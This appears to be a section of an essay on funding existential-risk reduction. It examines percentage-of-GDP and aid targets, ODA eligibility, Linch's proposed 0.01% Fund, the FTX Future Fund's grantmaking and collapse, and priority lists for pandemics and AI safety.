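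Competition between AI firms could matter more than any safety budget. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can raise or lower the chance of doom, depending on the size of the market. In a large enough market, firms race even though they expect to lose by reaching AGI. A government might then reduce the risk more by limiting firms' resources or helping them commit to caution than by giving them money for safety. Jones ends by asking whether to tax AI chips and spend the revenue on safety research, which would limit firms' resources somewhat while also funding safety.

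## Setting aside a fixed share of aid or national income

A government that accepts the economic case for reducing existential risk still has to find the money in every budget, and it can always put off dealing with a danger that has never happened. Fixing the amount in advance as a percentage is one way to avoid this. Hauke Hillebrandt proposes setting aside a share of national income. A smaller version would set aside a share of foreign aid, and a private version would ask the world's richest people to give away a fixed share of their wealth.

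### Hillebrandt's 1% of GDP

Hillebrandt's proposed agreement to spend 1% of GDP on reducing global risks would raise about $1.1 trillion a year if every country joined. In a talk on the proposal, Hillebrandt reviewed earlier agreements of this kind, including the United Nations target of giving 0.7% of national income as aid and NATO's target of spending 2% of GDP on defence.

He argues in *List of current research projects* that the agreement would lock in a very large and steady flow of money and stop countries from leaving the cost to others. The budget would also grow with the economy, which he sees as a hedge against new technologies. If AI doubled a country's output, for instance, the money for controlling AI's risks would double too, without another vote.

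An agreement to pay a fixed share prevents free riding only if the other countries would notice a broken promise and respond, perhaps by withholding their own payments. In the earlier example, a pathogen-detection system costs $100 million and is worth $20 million to each of 20 countries. If all 20 pay $5 million, each comes out $15 million ahead. But a country that lets the other 19 pay comes out $20 million ahead, so it has a reason to break its promise. A percentage makes cheating easier to notice, because anyone can compare the 0.4% a country paid with the 1% it promised, but it doesn't create a penalty.

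Funding tied to growth may also arrive at the wrong time. A dangerous AI system might appear before AI has raised GDP much, in which case the extra money would come too late. GDP can fall just when the need is greatest. In the donor countries it shrank by about 4% in 2020, the first year of Covid-19, and a 1% commitment would have shrunk by the same proportion.

Toby Ord suggested a similar level of spending in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. Times Higher Education's *Focus on existential threats, philosopher tells researchers* quotes his best-known comparison, that humanity spends more on ice cream each year than on making sure its technologies don't destroy it. Ord proposed raising spending on existential risk at least a hundredfold, which would bring it above spending on ice cream, and thought 1% of world output might be a good longer-term target.

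The ice cream comparison shows that current spending is small, but not what more spending would achieve. Another of Ord's examples is more useful to a funder. The body responsible for upholding the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, had an annual budget of $1.4 million, less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant. A funder could work out what a few million more dollars would buy there much more easily than what $1 trillion would buy across the whole field.

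### What happened to the 0.7% and 2% targets

Official development assistance (ODA), the standard measure of government aid, consists mainly of grants and cheap loans meant to promote the development and welfare of poorer countries. A committee of donors at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, decides what counts as ODA.

The OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026) puts ODA at $174.3 billion in 2025, or 0.26% of the donors' combined national income. If they had all met the 0.7% target, the total would have been about $470 billion. Of the 34 donors, only Norway, Luxembourg, Sweden and Denmark exceeded the target. Some of the others have never adopted a target of their own.

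Countries that reach the 0.7% target don't always stay there. Britain met it every year from 2013 to 2020, then set a lower target of 0.5% until its economy improved. Homi Kharas, who recounts this in a Brookings essay (2025), thinks the 0.7% target has less and less influence on domestic politics and doesn't bind medium-term budgets. Britain has since decided to cut aid to 0.3% and move the money to defence. Some of that 0.3% will be spent within Britain, and sheenless (2025) estimated in *The potential extent of UK ODA cuts* that only about 0.15% might be spent overseas.

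The defence target has a better record. According to ONE Data's *Security paradox*, most NATO members now spend at least 2% of GDP on defence, and increases in countries such as Poland reflect growing security pressures as well as promises to allies. A country's weapons protect that country first, whereas most of the benefit of aid goes to foreigners. Work on existential risk falls between the two, because it protects the taxpayers who fund it but protects everyone else just as much. Voters also can't see the threat as easily as they can see a hostile army. Most countries might therefore not meet Hillebrandt's target until after a frightening event.

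Meeting a spending target also doesn't guarantee the intended result. BISI's *NATO's 5% Target* says that European members have formally met the 2% target, but that euro-area procurement largely goes to existing weapons systems. It warns that defence companies could not absorb much more money efficiently. AI safety is a far smaller field, so it would have even more trouble absorbing extra money.

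A spending target also does not count useful measures that cost a government little. The Stimson Center's *There is More to NATO Burden Sharing Than the 2% Spending Dogma* gives the example of ASML, a Dutch company that does not sell its most advanced chipmaking machines to China. ASML gives up revenue for the sake of security, but this adds nothing to Dutch defence spending. Similarly, a government that made AI companies test their systems properly might reduce risk more than one that spent 1% of GDP, and still miss Hillebrandt's target.

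A spending target also needs a clear definition of what counts towards it. In 2025 NATO members agreed to raise their target to 5% of GDP by 2035, with 3.5% for core military spending and 1.5% for related purposes such as civil preparedness and resilience. Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung, a German political foundation, calls the definition of the 1.5% opaque. "Reducing global risks" is even vaguer. Without strict rules, a government could relabel its spending on flood defences, or even nuclear weapons, as risk reduction and claim to have met the target.

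The loose definition might let some NATO members fund protection against catastrophes under a pledge they have already made, since stockpiles of protective equipment and backup food supplies could plausibly count as resilience. Spending on AI alignment would be less likely to qualify.

A new percentage target would also have to compete with existing ones, because promising to spend a fixed share doesn't enlarge the budget. World military spending rose by 37% between 2015 and 2024, to $2.7 trillion, and Oman Observer's *A new framework for financing global security* says that most NATO members paid for their increases at the expense of other public spending, including aid in Britain, Canada and Germany.

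### What the richest 1% could give

Private donors wouldn't need a treaty. For Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, Moorhouse, Harris and colleagues, in *What if the 1% gave 10%?*, calculated what would happen if the richest 1% of people gave away 10% of their income or 2.5% of their wealth each year, whichever was higher. The calculation has four steps:

- The richest 1% earn about 19% of the world's income, or at least $18 trillion a year, so 10% of it is at least $1.8 trillion.
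- They own more than $210 trillion, so 2.5% of their wealth is at least $5.2 trillion.
- Charities already receive less than $1.6 trillion a year, even on the generous assumption that every country gives as much as the United States in proportion to its wealth.
- The extra giving would therefore be at least $3.5 trillion a year.

Almost all of this comes from the rule about wealth. If people gave only 10% of their income, as in the report's title, the same method guarantees about $0.2 trillion of extra giving. The larger figure also assumes that people could sell or hand over trillions of dollars of property and shares every year without lowering their price.

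Moorhouse and colleagues divide the $3.5 trillion among eleven goals, most of which concern poverty, disease, energy and farm animals. They allot $297 billion to preventing the next pandemic, $6 billion to permanently quadrupling philanthropic funding for reducing nuclear risk, and $1.5 billion to increasing AI safety funding tenfold. These three goals receive about 9% of the total, with 0.04% going to AI safety.

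The AI goal costs so little that a few billionaires could pay for it, whatever the rest of the richest 1% did. For AI, then, the calculation supports persuading particular donors more than establishing a worldwide norm. Pandemic prevention costs about 200 times as much and would need either governments or a great many donors.

### A share of world aid

Nobody seems to have published a detailed plan to give existential risk a fixed share of world aid. *The non-EA argument for increasing funding for AI safety* comes closest. It summarises the extension of Jones's model that uses aid budgets to measure concern for strangers, and suggests that AI safety could count as another form of foreign aid because it might save lives abroad cheaply. But it doesn't propose a percentage of aid, a fund to receive the money or anyone to run it.

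The first column below uses the OECD (2026) figure of $215.1 billion for aid in 2024. The last column uses the OECD's projection that aid in 2028 will be 6.6% lower than in 2025.

| Share of aid | 2024 | 2025 | 2028, in 2025 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $215 million | $174 million | $163 million |
| 1% | $2.15 billion | $1.74 billion | $1.63 billion |

These amounts are small for governments but large for this field. At 0.1%, the fund would be more than 120 times the Biological Weapons Convention's old budget. At 1%, it could cover Longview's tenfold increase for AI safety with some money left. But *The non-EA argument* puts current American spending on AI safety at $1–2 billion a year, several times what Longview's figures imply for the whole world. The gap probably reflects different definitions of AI safety, and the fund would have to choose one before it could measure its effect.

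A share of aid would provide much less stable funding than a share of GDP. In 2025 aid fell by 23.1% after adjustment for inflation and exchange rates, the largest fall on record, even though GDP grew by 1.7%. The United States cut its aid by 56.9%, which accounted for three-quarters of the total decline. If it had been giving 0.1% of its aid to existential-risk work, its contribution would have dropped from about $67 million to $29 million. A fund that received a fixed share of all aid would have lost nearly a quarter of its income for reasons unrelated to existential risk.

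Donors have also received a similar request before. In 2009 a United Nations forum recommended that at least 1% of development funding and 10% of humanitarian funding go to reducing the risk of disasters. PreventionWeb's *Aid investments in disaster risk reduction* describes a study of 24 leading donors, most of which were still not giving this work a significant share of their aid. Many had had little time to act on the recommendation, because the study covered the years just after a 2005 agreement on disasters. A request on behalf of AI alignment would be harder to make, because flood defences and storm warnings protect poor countries directly and plainly fit the purpose of aid.

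### Whether the work counts as aid

Much work on existential risk would not count as ODA. The OECD's *Converged Statistical Reporting Directives for the Creditor Reporting System* (2026), which the donors approved in May, class government money as "other official flows" if development isn't its main aim. The OECD's *Frequently asked questions on the ODA eligibility of COVID-19 related activities* (2023) describes a stricter test for research, which must address the problems of developing countries. Work that benefits rich countries just as much doesn't qualify. Cancer research qualifies only if it concentrates on cancers that are a heavy burden in developing countries. Covid-19 vaccine research generally didn't qualify, because the pandemic was a global problem.

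AI alignment research would fail to count as aid for the same reason, and it would look less like aid the better it protected everyone. Devpolicy (2011) lists a comparable distinction in nuclear policy, where work on civilian reactor safety counted as aid but work against the spread of nuclear weapons did not. The table applies these rules to some projects a fund might consider.

| Project | Would it count? | Reason |
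|---|---|---|
| Alignment research at a Californian university | No | Rich countries would benefit as much as poor ones |
| Disease surveillance in a developing country, for its own health authorities | Yes | It helps that country control outbreaks |
| Training AI safety researchers in a developing country | Possibly | It could strengthen the country's ability to do its own research |
| Preventing the spread of nuclear weapons | No, under the 2011 guidance | It was outside the definition of aid |
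| Vaccines for both rich and poor countries | Partly | Some of the doses would go to poor countries |

The OECD has a method for the last kind of case. CEPI, a coalition that funds vaccine development, supported work on Covid-19 vaccines for the whole world. In 2020 planners expected 1.05 billion of 2 billion doses to go to poorer countries, so donors could count 53% of the money they gave CEPI for this work as aid. The share rose to 88% after a later forecast that those countries would get 1.255 billion of 1.425 billion doses. The donors' statistical committee has made similar decisions about whole organisations. In a letter, the OECD (2019) told the World Organisation for Animal Health that 61% of contributions to it would count as aid.

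An existential-risk fund could also ask donors to count a percentage of its funding as aid, because most of the people it protected would live in developing countries. But CEPI's percentage was based on doses that could be counted and assigned to particular places, and there is no equivalent for a lower chance of extinction. Donors would have to accept a percentage based on population, and by that standard almost any research of worldwide benefit could qualify as mostly aid.

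Asking to be listed could also backfire, because a body that the donors refuse must wait five years before they will reconsider it, according to the OECD's *DAC List of ODA-eligible international organisations* (2016). Five years is a long time for a fund that wants to spend its money before advanced AI arrives.

Total Official Support for Sustainable Development (TOSSD) is a broader measure than ODA, and its task force decided that it should include research on problems that affect rich and poor countries equally. Existential-risk work might therefore count towards TOSSD, but the 0.7% target refers to ODA, so funding this work would not bring a government closer to the target.

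Governments could avoid this difficulty by using their aid spending only to calculate the contribution. A country that gave $10 billion in aid could pay another $10 million into the fund from a different budget and report none of it as ODA. The poor would lose nothing directly, but governments would then have little reason to base the sum on aid.

### What the poorest would lose

If the money came from aid, it would come from a budget that had just shrunk by a record amount. Aid that donor countries gave directly to the least developed countries fell by 25.8% in 2025, and humanitarian aid fell by 35.8% to $15.5 billion. Norad's *Dramatic cuts in aid* (2026), a statement from Norway's aid agency, cites studies in *The Lancet* estimating that the cuts could cause up to 22.6 million additional deaths by 2030.

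A 0.1% share of aid, or $174 million a year, is about a three-hundredth of what aid lost in 2025, but diverting it could still lead to many deaths. GiveWell's recommended charities save a life for every $5,000, and at that rate the money would save about 35,000 people a year. The same sum spent on Shulman and Thornley's programme would, by their figures, save an average of only about 2,000 to 11,000 people now alive.

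Most aid is less effective than those health charities, though. Donors spent $23 billion of their 2025 aid on refugees within their own borders, and some of the rest consisted of loans for projects that don't aim to save lives. Taking 0.1% from the least effective programmes might do little harm, but governments don't necessarily cut those first. The fall in humanitarian aid suggests that the neediest people have had little protection from cuts so far.

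Defenders of the idea can reply that poor countries would suffer most in a global catastrophe. Norad's description of the effects of the war in the Middle East gives this some support. The poorest households spend most of their income on food and fuel, so higher prices hit them hardest, and their governments have little money to shield them. A nuclear war that ruined harvests would presumably harm them in the same way on a far larger scale.

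This reply is convincing for famine and pandemics, but it doesn't apply to extinction, which would kill rich and poor alike. It therefore favours spending on resilient food supplies and disease surveillance over AI alignment. It also doesn't show that people in poor countries would choose to give up a clinic now for a slightly lower chance of catastrophe later.

### The quarrel over global public goods

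Aid officials and economists have argued for decades about whether aid should pay for global public goods, which benefit the whole world. Inge Kaul, an economist who helped develop the concept, argues on the Devpolicy Talks podcast that it should not. She says that aid comes from moral concern for the poor, while global public goods serve everyone's interests and so need new money on top of aid. She also says that governments have long diverted aid to such purposes in breach of international agreements.

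Civil society groups took the same view during the pandemic. The DAC-CSO Reference Group, which represents them in discussions with donors, wanted rich countries to use additional funds to support vaccines for poorer ones. It warned that taking the money from existing aid would set back efforts against poverty and other deadly diseases. The argument also applies to existential-risk work, perhaps more strongly, since vaccines at least reach identifiable people within a few years.

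The Center for Global Development, a think tank, makes a better case for spending aid on shared problems by limiting it to public goods that matter for development. It cites an estimate that early warning systems in developing countries could prevent $4–36 billion of losses from natural disasters each year for an investment of less than $1 billion. It also mentions a sixfold return on an extra $100 million for HIV vaccine research. If aid can achieve such returns, refusing to spend it on shared problems would hurt the people it is meant to help.

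Unlike most existential-risk work, however, these examples have measurable results. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give more to effective charities, considers global catastrophic risk one of the best causes but admits that the evidence for particular projects is weaker than in other areas. The Center for Global Development itself says that funders still need to agree on what counts as a development-relevant public good. Kaul's division seems better for AI alignment, while aid could reasonably fund early warning and disease surveillance in poor countries.

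*North Stars for Northern Donors in a Post-Aid World* (Gulrajani, 2026) proposes that donors negotiate a way out of ODA over the next decade and move towards financial instruments that better suit their purposes. If that happened, a fund set as a share of ODA would be tied to a measure that governments were abandoning.

### Who would control the money

Under the OECD's rules, a contribution to an international organisation counts as multilateral only if the donor gives up control of the money and it goes into a common pool. If the donor chooses the recipients and projects, the contribution counts as bilateral. A fund for existential risk could work either way. Donors might prefer to keep control, especially over research with military uses, but each would then be tempted to fund its own universities and companies. A common pool could pay for the best project in any country.

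Which institution held the pool would affect how much money it received. In 2025 donors cut their core contributions to the United Nations by 27%, and the United States cut its own by 87%. Core support for the World Bank rose by 6.4% that year, and support for regional development banks rose by 11.9%. On this evidence, donors would be more likely to pay into a World Bank fund, though a UN fund might seem more legitimate to countries that don't contribute much.

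Global Public Investment is a proposal to share control more widely, through a system in which all countries contribute, benefit and help manage the money. EWG-GPI (2021), a working group that promotes it, has pandemics and climate change in mind. Glennie (2025) renews the case for it at a time when the old system looks fragmented and unequal. The principle suits existential risk well because every country is exposed to that risk.

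Giving other countries a real vote over the fund might not produce the spending that advocates of AI safety want. Many countries have no large AI companies and few AI specialists, but they have experience of epidemics and failed harvests, so they might put most of the money into vaccines and food supplies. Donors could prevent that by reserving part of the fund for AI from the start, but they would then be making the most important decision before the other countries had a say.

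## The 0.01% Fund and the Future Fund

A government that reserved part of its budget for existential risk would still need projects to spend the money on. So few people work on these risks that a fund that waited for good applications might not get enough. In 2022 a researcher and a billionaire's foundation each designed a fund that would seek out projects. The researcher's 0.01% Fund never got past the proposal stage. The foundation's FTX Future Fund made $132 million of grants and investments in about four months, and collapsed less than nine months after it opened.

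### A target of one basis point

Linch, who wrote *.01% Fund* and had worked on similar questions at Rethink Priorities, wanted projects that could each cut existential risk by more than one basis point (a hundredth of a percentage point) if everything went well. He would accept a cost of $100 million to $1 billion per basis point, counting people's time as well as money.

The fund would have paid only for a project's early stages, giving between $30,000 and $10 million if the reasoning held together, nobody could find an obvious flaw and the work seemed unlikely to do serious harm. A project that did well could then take its results to a larger funder. Linch said the grants and applications he saw never came with a figure for how much risk they would remove. He thought a clear target would make people search harder for excellent projects, and that staff would get better at judging such figures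 by doing it all the time.

Toby Ord estimates that engineered pandemics have a 3% chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century. If he is right, a project that removed a twentieth of that risk would cut total existential risk by 15 basis points, which would be worth $1.5–15 billion at Linch's prices.

Most of the money would have gone to areas other than AI. Linch thought basis-point estimates would be of little use for AI because people understood too little about what would make it safer. He wanted the fund to favour areas where someone could trace how a project would block a particular route to disaster. He also suggested keeping salaries below those at the best AI safety projects, to avoid drawing people away from them. A fund that followed his plan would therefore do little about AI risk, which is what makes early funding seem urgent.

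### What a basis point costs

A basis point of extinction risk equals 800,000 expected deaths among people alive today, so Linch's range of $100 million to $1 billion per basis point is $125 to $1,250 per life. Even if future generations counted for nothing, the fund's projects would be 4 to 40 times as cost-effective as GiveWell's charities, which save a life for $5,000.

This comparison depends on some generous assumptions. It treats every existential catastrophe as extinction, although a permanent worldwide tyranny might kill far fewer people. It also leaves out timing, although a catastrophe near the end of the century would mostly kill people who are not yet born. And it assumes that the projects work. If nine in ten achieved nothing, the cost would rise to between $1,250 and $12,500 per life, and the projects at the upper end of that range would do less for people now alive than the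 health charities.

The price range came from a question that Linch had put to other effective altruists a few months earlier, in *How many EA 2021 $s would you trade off against a 0.01%* (2021). He was comfortable paying about $100 million for a basis point if the estimate was solid, and leaned towards paying $300 million if the opportunity wouldn't last. At $1 billion he would fund research and early work but weakly opposed paying for the whole project, and well above $10 billion he was against it. He had started from a single project, which he didn't name, that people had come to think worth funding, and then adjusted for his own optimism and for money the movement might receive later. Other people reached very different figures:

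| Price of one basis point | Cost per life, if 8 billion would die | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| $34–340 million | $43–425 | A belief that one fund's grants do 10 to 100 times as much good as global health grants |
| $100 million–1 billion | $125–1,250 | Linch's range |
| About $1 billion | $1,250 | A commenter's gut feeling |
| $3.5 billion | $4,400 | What health charities would need to save 0.01% of 7 billion people |
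| $20 billion | $25,000 | A deliberately cautious figure for research on responding faster to new pathogens |

The highest figure is almost 600 times the lowest, partly because people were answering different questions. The $3.5 billion figure is the most that someone who cares only about present people should pay before switching to health charities. The lowest range estimates the actual cost of a basis point, but the person who calculated it called the method wrong because it assumed the answer and worked backwards. The $20 billion figure comes from an interview with Ajeya Cotra of Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, and another commenter pointed out that she expected work on AI to be better value.

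Shulman and Thornley, who estimated the cost of an actual programme, assumed $8–40 billion per basis point. Their figure includes disasters that kill most people but not everyone, so it isn't strictly comparable, but it gives more reason to think Linch's range is too low than too high. By September 2022, Linch also leaned towards thinking it was too low. He called the range "relatively off-the-cuff and very not robust" and worried that people would base large decisions on it and then cite one another.

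A wrong price could do damage. Ord puts the existential risk from asteroids this century at one in a million, or a hundredth of a basis point. A funder who took Linch's prices literally would therefore pay no more than $1–10 million to eliminate that risk. Chevalier estimates that the United States has spent up to $3 billion on planetary defence.

### Why the estimates would be too high

A fund that chooses projects by their estimated effect will tend to choose those with overestimated effects. Suppose that 100 people apply and that each project would cut risk by half a basis point. Half of the applicants estimate this correctly, a quarter guess half the true figure and a quarter guess double. If the fund requires a full basis point, it will pick the 25 projects with doubled estimates. It will expect a total reduction of 25 basis points but get only 12.5, even if every applicant is honest.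 Applicants who know the threshold also have a reason to exaggerate.

Linch agreed that the fund might pay for projects that "collectively save like 10 Earths", but he thought the worry was overstated. He expected the staff to improve with practice. People who make their case in words are biased in the same way, he said, and their bias is harder to spot without a number to check. He also thought overpaying at the start would do limited harm, because larger funders can reassess projects before committing tens or hundreds of millions of dollars.

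That last point is his best answer, but it works only if the later funders reassess the work. If they treat the first grant as proof of quality, the error will grow with the budget, much as Linch feared with his own price range. One commenter gave the example of ALLFED, which studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe. Some funders thought less of it because its estimates of its own cost-effectiveness seemed too high. The commenter wanted the fund to make its own estimates and put more work into them as the grants got larger.

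Another commenter asked Linch to list some existing projects and say how much risk each one removed. He had no such estimate for any project, so he had proposed a test for grants without having tried it on one. He said much of the work so far had gone into building up the effective altruism movement and setting priorities, and with AI he couldn't confidently say whether people were raising or lowering the risk. He expected future engineering projects, such as refuges or better vaccine technology, to be easier to assess.

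Measuring a project by the basis points it cuts from total extinction risk also makes its value depend on other risks. Suppose a project eliminates a 1% risk of extinction from pandemics. If there are no other risks, it cuts the total from 1% to 0%, a gain of 100 basis points. If there is also an independent 99% risk from AI, it cuts the total from 99.01% to 99%, a gain of 1 basis point. Someone who is pessimistic about AI would therefore value the same project at a hundredth as much. The commenter who raised this suggested measuring the proportional rise in the chance of survival, which is about 1% in both cases.

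This would let people who disagree about AI agree on how to rank pandemic projects. It wouldn't settle how much to pay for them, because removing one danger is worth less if something else is likely to destroy civilisation anyway. Linch had used basis points because they were simple and made comparison with other funders easier, but he hadn't decided which measure was better.

He also had no plans to launch the fund by September 2022, six months after he proposed it.

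### A competition for ideas

Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, provided most of the Future Fund's money. The fund aimed to spend between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year but didn't disclose an endowment, according to *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (Howcroft, 2023). Its purpose was to improve humanity's long-term prospects, and its scope included economic growth and space governance as well as existential risk.

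As one of its first steps, the FTX Future Fund (2022) asked the public for project ideas. It gave people a week to enter and offered $5,000 for each idea it added to the list of projects on its website. Its example entry described a centre that would look for unknown pathogens in wastewater or samples from travellers.

The Future Fund received nearly 1,000 ideas, about twice as many as it had expected. *Awards for the Future Fund's Project Ideas Competition* lists six winners, including a service to collect high-quality human judgements for AI alignment research and rules for approving medicines faster in a catastrophe. The fund also awarded $5,000 for a list of projects in the wrong format and $1,000 to each of 15 runners-up, for a total of $50,000 in prizes.

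The staff were surprised that most of the ideas they liked were already familiar to them. The entries helped mainly by reminding them of a project or describing it clearly. No entry seemed to deserve more than the standard prize. They found an idea much more useful if it set out a specific approach, and if it explained why ordinary businesses wouldn't do the work anyway.

A public vote would have produced a different list. A reader found that none of the three publicly posted winning ideas was among the 75 with the most votes. But voters mostly saw the first entries, and the entry with the most votes at one stage was also the oldest, so this isn't strong evidence about whose judgement was better.

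### Three ways of making grants

For actual grants, the FTX Future Fund (2022) used three methods. By June it had made 262 grants and investments:

| Method | Grants and investments | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | $31 million | $185,000 |
| Open call | 69 | $26 million | $377,000 |
| Chosen by staff | 25 | $73 million | $2.9 million |

The open call let anyone apply over three weeks. More than 1,700 did, and the fund accepted 4% of them. It answered most people within two weeks, but the work took twice as long as its staff had hoped, largely because they argued over borderline cases. They wanted founders from outside effective altruism but got few. They also asked for projects that could start small and grow very large, but instead received requests for tens or hundreds of millions of dollars at once.

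A reader objected that three weeks was too short for someone with a full-time job and no contacts in the field to plan a new organisation. Another, who followed Bankman-Fried on Twitter, heard about the fund only in mid-April, after the deadline. The result may therefore reflect the short deadline more than the number of outside founders.

Regranting meant giving other people money to give away. More than 100 regrantors received budgets ranging from $100,000 to a few million dollars. When a regrantor recommended a grant, staff checked it mainly for possible harm and conflicts of interest, and usually approved it within 72 hours. The fund paid regrantors based on how much they gave and how well, and part of their pay depended on whether the fund later backed the same projects.

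Regranting was the method closest to proactive funding, because a regrantor could approach someone who hadn't thought of applying. One regrantor read a paper on the Biological Weapons Convention by Braden Leach, a law student at Berkeley, and offered to fund him to work on biosecurity. The fund approved the grant within 24 hours, in time for him to turn down a law firm. But over half of the regrantors had made no grants by June.

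The staff liked regranting best. It took less than half as much of their time per dollar as the open call, and it mostly funded projects they wouldn't otherwise have heard about. But the fund was judging its own grants after a few months, before most of them could have achieved much. One reader suggested a better test, which was to wait a few years and compare applicants who had narrowly qualified for a grant with those who had narrowly missed out. The fund had also chosen its regrantors partly at random, so researchers could have compared different kinds of regrantor. It planned to review the trial systematically after October 2022, but it had no staff left by November.

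More than half of the money went through conventional grants to organisations the staff already knew. The largest were $15 million to Longview Philanthropy and about $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs conferences and supports student groups. Fortune (2022) reported that Longview's website listed two people from the Future Fund as advisers: its chief executive, Nick Beckstead, and William MacAskill, a philosopher who advised the fund. People in a small field often know one another, which doesn't make the grants bad, but a funder that starts with its own contacts needs someone independent to check the results.

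Effective altruism itself received $34 million, compared with $30 million for biological risks and recovery from catastrophe and $20 million for AI. At Linch's prices, $132 million should reduce existential risk by 0.13 to 1.3 basis points. Nobody knows whether it did, and in June the fund was still working on a standard way to estimate the cost-effectiveness of its grants.

It had also begun recruiting for a start-up it would create itself, and it planned to find founders for other projects it wanted. These were the most proactive parts of its plan, and it had barely started them.

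### What the collapse did to grantees

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and the Future Fund's team resigned within a day of the filing. Prosecutors accused Bankman-Fried of stealing billions of dollars from customers, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. Bloomberg's *Sam Bankman-Fried's Red Flags Were Seen in All Corners of His Empire* quoted an unnamed person familiar with the fund as saying it would never pay about $90 million of the grants it had promised.

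Korbinian Kettnaker had started a four-year PhD at Cambridge that October, relying on a $158,000 grant that hadn't yet arrived. Howcroft reports that his college gave him until 31 January to find other money. He couldn't find any and left the next day.

People who had already received their grants might have to return the money. American bankruptcy law lets the administrators of a failed company try to recover payments it made in the 90 days before it filed, and in some circumstances up to two years before. 1Day Sooner, a non-profit that works on vaccines and pandemic preparedness, told Bloomberg that it was keeping $350,000 unspent. It had already spent an earlier $25,000, which turned out to have come from one of the bankrupt companies.

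Two organisations avoided all this by declining the money. Our World in Data, which publishes statistics on global problems, turned down $7.5 million after checking the offer, and MITRE, a research organisation, turned down $485,000 for work on bioweapons. Neither would say why. Most small charities couldn't have done the same, since investors with far more resources had examined FTX and found nothing wrong.

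Many grantees gave the money back. Effective Ventures, an umbrella charity for several effective altruism projects, agreed to repay about $26.8 million, according to Protos' *FTX-funded charity Effective Ventures agrees to return donations*, and then planned to turn those projects into separate organisations. BERI, which supports researchers on existential risk, returned everything it had received from FTX. Open Philanthropy's *FTX Examiner Report* quotes a court-appointed examiner who found that the administrators had collected about $70 million from over 50 non-profits without going to court. That figure covers donations from the whole FTX group, not only the Future Fund. Grantees that hadn't returned their money couldn't be reasonably sure of keeping it until November 2024, which *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* gives as the deadline for new claims.

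The fund failed because it promised money that depended on the fortunes of one man's companies, not because of how it found projects. If it had promised only cash it already held in a separate account, Kettnaker might have received his grant, but the administrators could still have tried to recover the donation behind it. A large fund therefore needs several donors, or an endowment old enough that its donors' creditors can't reclaim it.

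The collapse would also have damaged the 0.01% Fund if anyone had launched it. Linch had expected successful projects to move on to larger funders. He named four, including the Future Fund and Longview, which had just received $15 million from the Future Fund.

### Two lists of possible projects

Anyone who started a similar fund today could begin with lists that other people have already made. Ord's book *The Precipice* has an appendix of about 50 recommendations for policy and research. Rethink Priorities (2023) published a list of 20 projects, which it had cut down from about 300 ideas. The two lists have little in common:

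| Subject | Ord | Rethink Priorities |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 4 | 11 |
| Pandemics | 6 | 5 |
| Nuclear weapons | 7 | 0 |
| Climate and environment | 11 | 0 |
| Asteroids, volcanoes and exploding stars | 10 | 0 |
| General, or more than one risk | 12 | 4 |

Ord has only four entries on AI, although he considers it the greatest risk, and they are broad, such as technical research on alignment. Rethink Priorities assumed that AI accounts for a large majority of existential risk and was looking for ideas for new organisations. Its favourites included recruiting security experts to protect AI companies' models from theft and helping researchers move from making AI more powerful to making it safer. Another was finding customers for equipment that kills airborne germs, so that manufacturers would still be in business when a pandemic came.

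Only governments can carry out much of Ord's list. A private fund can't take American missiles off high alert or renew an arms treaty, though it could pay people to argue for both. It could also fund some of his research proposals, such as finding the sites of all past supereruptions. Ord proposes raising the budget of the Biological Weapons Convention from $1.4 million to $80 million a year and giving it the power to investigate suspected breaches. A rich donor could easily afford that sum, but the member states would have to grant the power to investigate.

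Rethink Priorities made its list quickly. About 80% of the ideas came from outside the team. Three researchers scored each one in roughly two minutes, asked one or two specialists in each field to comment on the best, and then spent about half an hour on each of the top 30. They left out some promising ideas that were confidential or too risky to publish. They thought there was a 40% chance that they would drop any given project after another 5 to 10 hours of study, so they would expect to drop about 8 of the 20 projects on the list. That is reasonable for a first draft, but a fund should pay for those extra hours of study before funding a project.

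Some ideas from the Future Fund's competition also appear on the Rethink Priorities list, including support for independent researchers, which won a prize, and a project to evaluate past grants, which was a runner-up. This fits the Future Fund's experience that most good ideas were already familiar. Founders are harder to find than ideas. Rethink Priorities thought the value of nearly every project on its list would depend on who ran it, and that only a few well-placed people should attempt the more sensitive ones, such as persuading AI companies to agree on safety standards or investigating dangerous laboratories.

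The team planned to find some of those founders itself, study the most promising projects, focus on AI during 2023 and help set up new organisations. But it was still raising money for its own staff when it published the list. It is unclear whether the plan led to any new organisations.

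## Disaster and pandemic funds that commit money in advance

The Future Fund looked for projects early but promised money it didn't securely hold. Governments and aid agencies have tried several other ways of committing money in advance, mostly for epidemics and floods. Because these disasters recur, people can check whether the money arrived in time and helped.

### The WHO list and CEPI

The World Health Organization (WHO) and CEPI, the vaccine coalition, come closest to linking a priority list to a fund. WHO lists the pathogens that most need research, and CEPI used WHO's work as a starting point when choosing which vaccines to fund.

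For WHO's *Pathogens prioritization* (2024), more than 200 scientists assessed 1,652 pathogens in 28 families of viruses and one group of bacteria. According to the WHO agenda, a separate group of experts for each family decided whether any member could cause an international health emergency and proposed a "prototype" that researchers could study as a stand-in for its relatives. An advisory committee then reviewed all the families together and could adjust the groups' advice. The committee was planned to have 40 to 50 experts, according to Health Policy Watch's *WHO Consults Scientists Over Pathogens With Pandemic Potential*.

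The groups often lacked evidence about how a pathogen spreads, how severe an illness it causes or how it passes from animals to people. WHO thought their consistent results supported the method. But all the groups followed the same procedure, so its flaws could have skewed their results in the same way. Knowing which pathogens could cause an emergency is also not enough to determine which vaccine would do the most good per dollar.

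One entry, Disease X, stands for a serious epidemic caused by a pathogen that nobody has yet identified. WHO (2022) included it in its plan for the review. It is a reminder to reserve some money for unknown pathogens. Nobody can make a vaccine against an unknown virus, so that money has to go to methods that scientists can adapt quickly once they identify it.

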